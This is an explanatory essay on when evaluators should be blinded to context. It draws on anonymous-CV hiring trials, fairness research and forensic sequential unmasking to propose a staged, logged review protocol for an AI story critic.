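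A critic of a revision needs to know what the last reviewer asked for. Suppose an editor told a novelist to cut the prologue, and a new critic then complains that the book starts without background. The novelist could put the prologue back and receive the first complaint again. One model call can check whether the novelist carried out each request, and another can judge the new version without seeing the requests. If the feedback from the second call is to add a prologue, the editor can see that it conflicts with the earlier request and choose between them.

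Some serious problems are hard to detect in the work alone. If six sentences in a paper also appear in an older one, a reader needs both authors' names to know whether the writer reused their own words or took somebody else's. Evidence of fabricated data may be in files that reviewers never see. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data behind a 2012 paper about honesty. In the spreadsheet, the distances customers had supposedly driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, unlike real driving distances, and about half of the data were in a different font. A conflict of interest, such as payment from a drug's manufacturer, may leave no trace in the paper unless the authors declare it.

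### Anonymous job applications that backfired

The best evidence that hiding identity can harm the people it is meant to protect comes from hiring. In 2009 and 2010, the French public employment service offered to remove names and other personal details from CVs before sending them to employers. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the programme. Firms could decline to take part, but among those that agreed, job openings were randomly assigned to receive either anonymous or ordinary CVs.

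J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that the trial followed 1,268 candidates for 598 jobs. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies.) The trial counted people as minority candidates if they were immigrants, children of immigrants or residents of deprived neighbourhoods. Minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates with ordinary CVs, and about 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points, although firms held about as many interviews and made about as many job offers as before.

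One reason is that the firms that volunteered were already unusually favourable to minority candidates, and anonymous CVs prevented them from acting on this. Another is that hiding a candidate's background also hid the likely reason for gaps in their work history. Employers in the trial gave less weight to these gaps when they knew the candidate belonged to a minority, perhaps because they knew minority candidates have more trouble finding work.

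An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a judgment less accurate. Groups A and B have the same number of applicants, and half of each group are strong workers. Group B faces discrimination, so even its strong workers often have gaps in their records.

| | Group A | Group B | Group hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong workers with a gap | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Weaker workers with a gap | 30% | 50% | 40% |
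| Chance that someone with a gap is strong | 25% | 44% | 38% |

The last row divides the first percentage by the sum of the first two. An employer who can't see the group will estimate a 38% chance that anyone with a gap is strong, which is too low for group B and too high for group A. Half of each group is strong, so group membership alone isn't evidence of ability, but it changes what a gap indicates about ability. This fits the definition of relevance that Ballantyne and Celniker use, because they accept that whether something is good evidence depends on the other evidence available.

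Letting candidates explain gaps in their employment might work better than restoring their names, since "my employer closed" is more informative than a surname. Similarly, an AI critic reviewing a study with only 14 patients needs to know whether the disease is so rare that 14 is a large sample.

The French government abandoned its plan for compulsory anonymous CVs in 2015, partly because of this trial. But a compulsory scheme could have had a quite different effect. As J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* points out, it would also have covered the firms that declined to take part in the trial, which were less favourable to minority candidates.

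An Australian trial also found that hiding identity removed an advantage. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked over 2,100 public servants to choose five of 16 invented candidates for a senior job. Some participants saw CVs with numbers instead of names. The others saw the same CVs with names, and half of them saw a man's name on a given CV while the rest saw a woman's.

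Compared with no name, a woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. These effects are small. With five places for 16 candidates, the average chance is 31%, and a 2.9% increase raises it to about 32%. A woman's name helped the one candidate identified as Indigenous on the CV much more, increasing her chance by 22.2%. Other minority candidates mostly gained too, but none of those differences was statistically significant on its own.

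The participants knew they were in a study and that nobody would get the job, so they may have favoured diversity more than they would in real hiring. Hiscox and colleagues excluded the few who seemed to have guessed the study's purpose, and the results did not change. Agencies also varied widely, and some showed no significant preference for women or minorities.

Anonymity has helped elsewhere. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans studied anonymous applications for public jobs in Gothenburg, Sweden, and found in 2012 that anonymity raised the chances of an interview for women and people of non-Western origin. IZA's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, an overview of experiments in four European countries, concludes that anonymity can make access to jobs fairer but cannot prevent all discrimination. The results seem to depend on the evaluators, because hiding names helps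 groups they dislike and harms groups they favour.

Blinding may also have little effect when the hidden trait influences the work itself. Ballantyne and Celniker describe a study of grant applications to the Gates Foundation in which men did better than women even though reviewers did not see names. Differences in how men and women used language explained the gap. Ballantyne and Celniker suggest that journals could hide more of an author's style by first showing reviewers only a bare report of the findings. This would be reasonable for a research paper, but removing a story's style would substantially change the story.

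The Australian result matters less for an AI critic than the French one. An organisation that wants more women in senior jobs has a goal separate from judging CVs, and can pursue it openly after scoring them. But if a critic misreads a gap in a record, its assessment of that record is wrong.

### Fairness that recognises differences

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo argue that a fair AI system should not always treat groups alike. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that answered a question about the draft identically for both would be wrong. The researchers also argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist, because the first insult repeats a widespread stereotype.

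Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise real differences between groups and whether they avoid inventing differences where none matter. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising real differences. A developer who tells a critic to ignore race could therefore make it ignore race even in work about race. In a novel about segregation, for example, a white shopkeeper and a black customer can say the same words with very different consequences.

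Dialect is a harder case. In African American English, "She been married", with a stress on "been", means that she got married long ago and is still married. A critic that treats standard English as the only correct kind will mark this as a mistake. It has to recognise the dialect to judge the sentence fairly, but it doesn't have to know the author's race. The developer can say in the rubric that the story uses African American English, then test whether changing the author's name affects the feedback.

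### Dividing the review into stages

Ballantyne and Celniker think small changes to the review process can resolve most conflicts between blinding and other values. Software can check a manuscript for self-plagiarism before reviewers see it, and an editor can check for conflicts of interest after the blind review but before accepting the paper. Even an editor who wants to publish famous authors can wait until reviewers have found more good papers than the journal has room for before looking at the names.

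Registered reports use a similar arrangement for planned studies. A journal first reviews the question and methods and accepts or rejects the study in principle. After the researchers collect the data, reviewers check whether they followed the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. The results can't turn reviewers against the methods, because reviewers judge the methods before there are any results.

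This reply works well when the hidden information matters only to a later decision, but less well when a blind stage eliminates people. In the French trial, a candidate rejected for a gap never reached the interview where they could have explained it. If an AI critic rejects every story that scores below 5 before anyone tells it the genre, some good stories will never reach the next stage. A first stage should therefore reject work only for reasons that the later information couldn't change, such as exceeding a word limit.

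Staging also takes longer, and it assumes that evaluators can use new information without letting it distort their earlier judgments. Forensic scientists have considered this problem for longer than most reviewers.

### What fingerprint examiners know about a suspect

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the US forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, notes that Mayfield was Muslim and had represented a man accused of terrorist activities, and that this may have biased the examiners. Official investigators also blamed circular reasoning. After seeing similarities between the two prints, the examiners had used Mayfield's clear print to look for more details in the smudged one from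 Madrid, and thought they saw some that weren't there.

Experiments suggest that a story about a suspect can sway a fingerprint examiner. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and the fingerprint examiner David Charlton gave six experts pairs of prints that each had judged years before. Some pairs came with a story, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. When there was a story, the experts changed 17% of their earlier judgments, a figure that *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* also cites. However, that was only four of 24 judgments, and examiners sometimes contradict themselves without hearing any story.

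The facial recognition study found the same kind of bias in a different task. Participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a person looked more like the criminal after reading that the person had committed similar crimes before, although the researchers had assigned that history at random. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review of 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that found confirmation bias. The evidence that context can sway forensic judgments therefore extends beyond Dror and Charlton's six examiners.

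Some forensic scientists reply that context makes their decisions more accurate, and a confession can be good evidence of guilt. But *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by William Thompson in which irrelevant details make an examiner more willing to declare a match, which can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, adds that the court may count the same evidence twice. If an eyewitness's statement sways the DNA examiner, it influences the jury both directly and through the laboratory's result. Similarly, if an AI critic raises a score because the author won a prize, and the editor also considers the prize, the prize is counted twice.

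### Unmasking in sequence

An examiner who compares fingerprints or DNA eventually has to see the suspect's. In 2008 a group of scientists proposed sequential unmasking, a procedure for DNA evidence in which examiners analyse and document the crime-scene sample before they see the suspect's DNA profile. They may revise their analysis afterwards if they record the changes.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because recording a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, also limits the changes. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add details to the first analysis but not delete any. It could also have examiners record how confident they are in each detail before they see the suspect's sample. They could then easily revise a tentative judgment,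 but revising a confident one might require a second examiner who hasn't seen that sample, or might not be allowed.

An expanded form from 2021, LSU-E, covers any kind of information and orders it by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly a fact pushes the examiner toward a conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning varies from one examiner to another. Relevance is how much the task depends on it. Examiners start with the evidence itself, then see the other facts in order, beginning with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a worksheet on which examiners rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 on all three criteria.

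The same worksheet could help the developer of an AI critic. The ratings below are invented, for a critic that scores a story's quality.

| Information | Biasing power | Objectivity | Relevance | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story | 1 | 5 | 5 | Show it first |
| Genre and intended readers | 2 | 4 | 5 | Show it second |
| The author's explanation of the ending | 4 | 2 | 3 | Show it after the critic has judged the ending |
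| An earlier score | 5 | 2 | 3 | Keep it from the critic |
| The author's prizes | 5 | 5 | 1 | Keep them from the critic |

The criteria can conflict. A prize is an objective fact but irrelevant to the judgment. The author's explanation is relevant but could persuade the critic that the ending is clearer than it is. Dror would usually show a fact that is very relevant and hardly biasing, but might decide differently about one that is mildly relevant and extremely biasing. No formula combines the three ratings, so people still have to make the decision themselves, and the worksheet helps them explain it.

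### Does the order make a difference?

The evidence that context can sway examiners is much stronger than the evidence that sequencing protects them. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested sequencing directly by asking 308 lay people to use a standard scoring tool to judge how likely an invented offender was to commit another crime. One group saw only the facts the tool required, another saw irrelevant facts before using it, and a third saw the same irrelevant facts afterwards.

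The irrelevant facts biased people's judgments equally, whether people saw them before or after using the tool. Critics of the experiment objected that under LSU-E, examiners are supposed to leave out irrelevant facts rather than reveal them late. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance about which facts are relevant, so they often use irrelevant ones.

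Another objection is that once everyone had used the tool, the researchers told them the correct score. This gave all three groups the same starting point, but it also removed any benefit that sequencing might have had for the scoring itself. The experiment therefore shows that people with a correct score in front of them can still depart from it when they learn something irrelevant, but not whether they would have scored more accurately before learning it.

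Evidence from peer review is a little more encouraging. After blind reviewers at the WSDM conference learned the authors' names, they did not clearly change more scores than non-blind reviewers did. But this doesn't show that a final judgment after full disclosure is as fair as a blind one. The safest use of staging is therefore to preserve the blind judgment and keep irrelevant facts from whoever sets the final score, even late in the process.

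### A staged protocol for an AI critic

A fingerprint examiner who has learned a suspect's name can't return to the first stage, but software can run an AI critic in a fresh context at each stage and control exactly what it receives. The following protocol combines the forensic rules with the evidence about AI critics, but it has not been tested as a whole.

1. Send the work alone to the critic several times. Record each score and every fault, with the passage that contains it.
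2. In new calls, send the work, its genre, readers and purpose, and the faults from the first stage, but not the first scores. The critic must keep, withdraw or change each fault and give a reason. It may add others, and then it scores the work.
3. If the work is a revision, use a separate call to check it against the last reviewer's requests.
4. Fix the quality score. Then reveal the author, funding, sources and use of AI to a person who decides whether to accept the work but can't change its score.
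5. If this information raises a question about the text, put the question to a fresh critic without saying where it came from.

At each stage, the software logs what the critic received, what it replied and what changed.

Suppose an author writes a story called "The Night Bus" for adults in their first year of learning English, and the publisher allows only 600 common words. The story's purpose is not obvious from the text.

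| Stage | New information | Average score | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4.2 | Faults: repeated words, very short sentences, a chance meeting that solves the plot |
| 2 | Genre, readers and word limit | 6.1 | Withdrawn: the repetition and short sentences, which help learners. Kept: the chance meeting. Added: "kicked the bucket", which learners may take literally |
| 3 | The editor's last requests | Not rescored | The author has cut the second driver, but who owns the dog is still unclear |
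| 4 | Author, rights and a plagiarism check, shown only to the editor | Fixed at 6.1 | Six sentences match a 2009 textbook by the same author. The editor asks who owns the rights |

With the context in the second stage, the critic drops two faults and finds a new one, so the context doesn't simply make it kinder. If each average comes from ten calls and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the rise of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 0.2, so noise can't explain it. But the second prompt also contains a list of faults and extra instructions. To measure the effect of the line about genre and readers, the developer can rerun the second prompt without it.

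The forensic limits on changes need adjusting. A rule against deleting anything from the first analysis would be too strict, because the critic was right to withdraw its complaint about short sentences. The confidence rule is more useful, and the software can measure confidence by counting how many blind calls report the same fault. If nine of the ten blind calls objected to the chance meeting and the critic withdraws that objection in the second stage, a fresh critic should receive the passage and the genre and judge the passage independently.

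### Who should check the log

Someone with no stake in whether the work succeeds should inspect the log. This could be a magazine editor who isn't handling the story, or a teacher from another class. The developer, who has a reason to find that the critic works, can help them read the log but shouldn't be the only one to inspect it.

Knowing a verdict can bias the inspector who is checking it. Dror describes a 2024 Oregon case in which a court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had confirmed the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew them. An inspector of an AI critic should therefore look first at the disputed passage and its genre, decide whether the passage has a fault, and only then read the critic's verdict.

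Since there isn't time to inspect every change, the inspector can check every work whose score crossed the pass mark, every work on which the critic withdrew a confident objection, and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include works whose scores stayed the same, because the critic may have failed to respond to information that mattered.

A change is justified if the new information alters what the passage does for its readers, and the critic can point to both. "Learners need repeated words, and 'ticket' appears five times on page 1" meets this standard. These changes would not:

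- The critic raises the score after learning the genre but names no passage that the genre affects.
- It withdraws the objection to the chance meeting because the story is for learners, who dislike lazy plots as much as anybody else.
- It learns by accident that the author has won a prize, and the "chance meeting" becomes a "bold use of coincidence".
- It lowers the score because the author reused six sentences. That may be a reason to reject the story, but the sentences are no worse than before.

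A plausible reason can still hide a bias, since language models are good at producing reasons. The inspector can test a suspicious change in the critic's feedback by replacing the new information with something different. Suppose the critic withdrew its objection to short sentences when the prompt said the story was for learners. If it also withdraws the objection when the prompt describes a literary story for experienced readers, the needs of learners were not the real reason.

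Some biases appear only across many works. Suppose the second stage raises the scores of 40 out of 100 stories by well-known authors and 20 out of 100 by unknown ones. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Well-known authors may write more in genres that benefit from disclosure, so the inspector should compare stories within each genre. If the difference remains, the authors' identities may be leaking into the second stage, for example through a description of the story's purpose that mentions an earlier bestseller.
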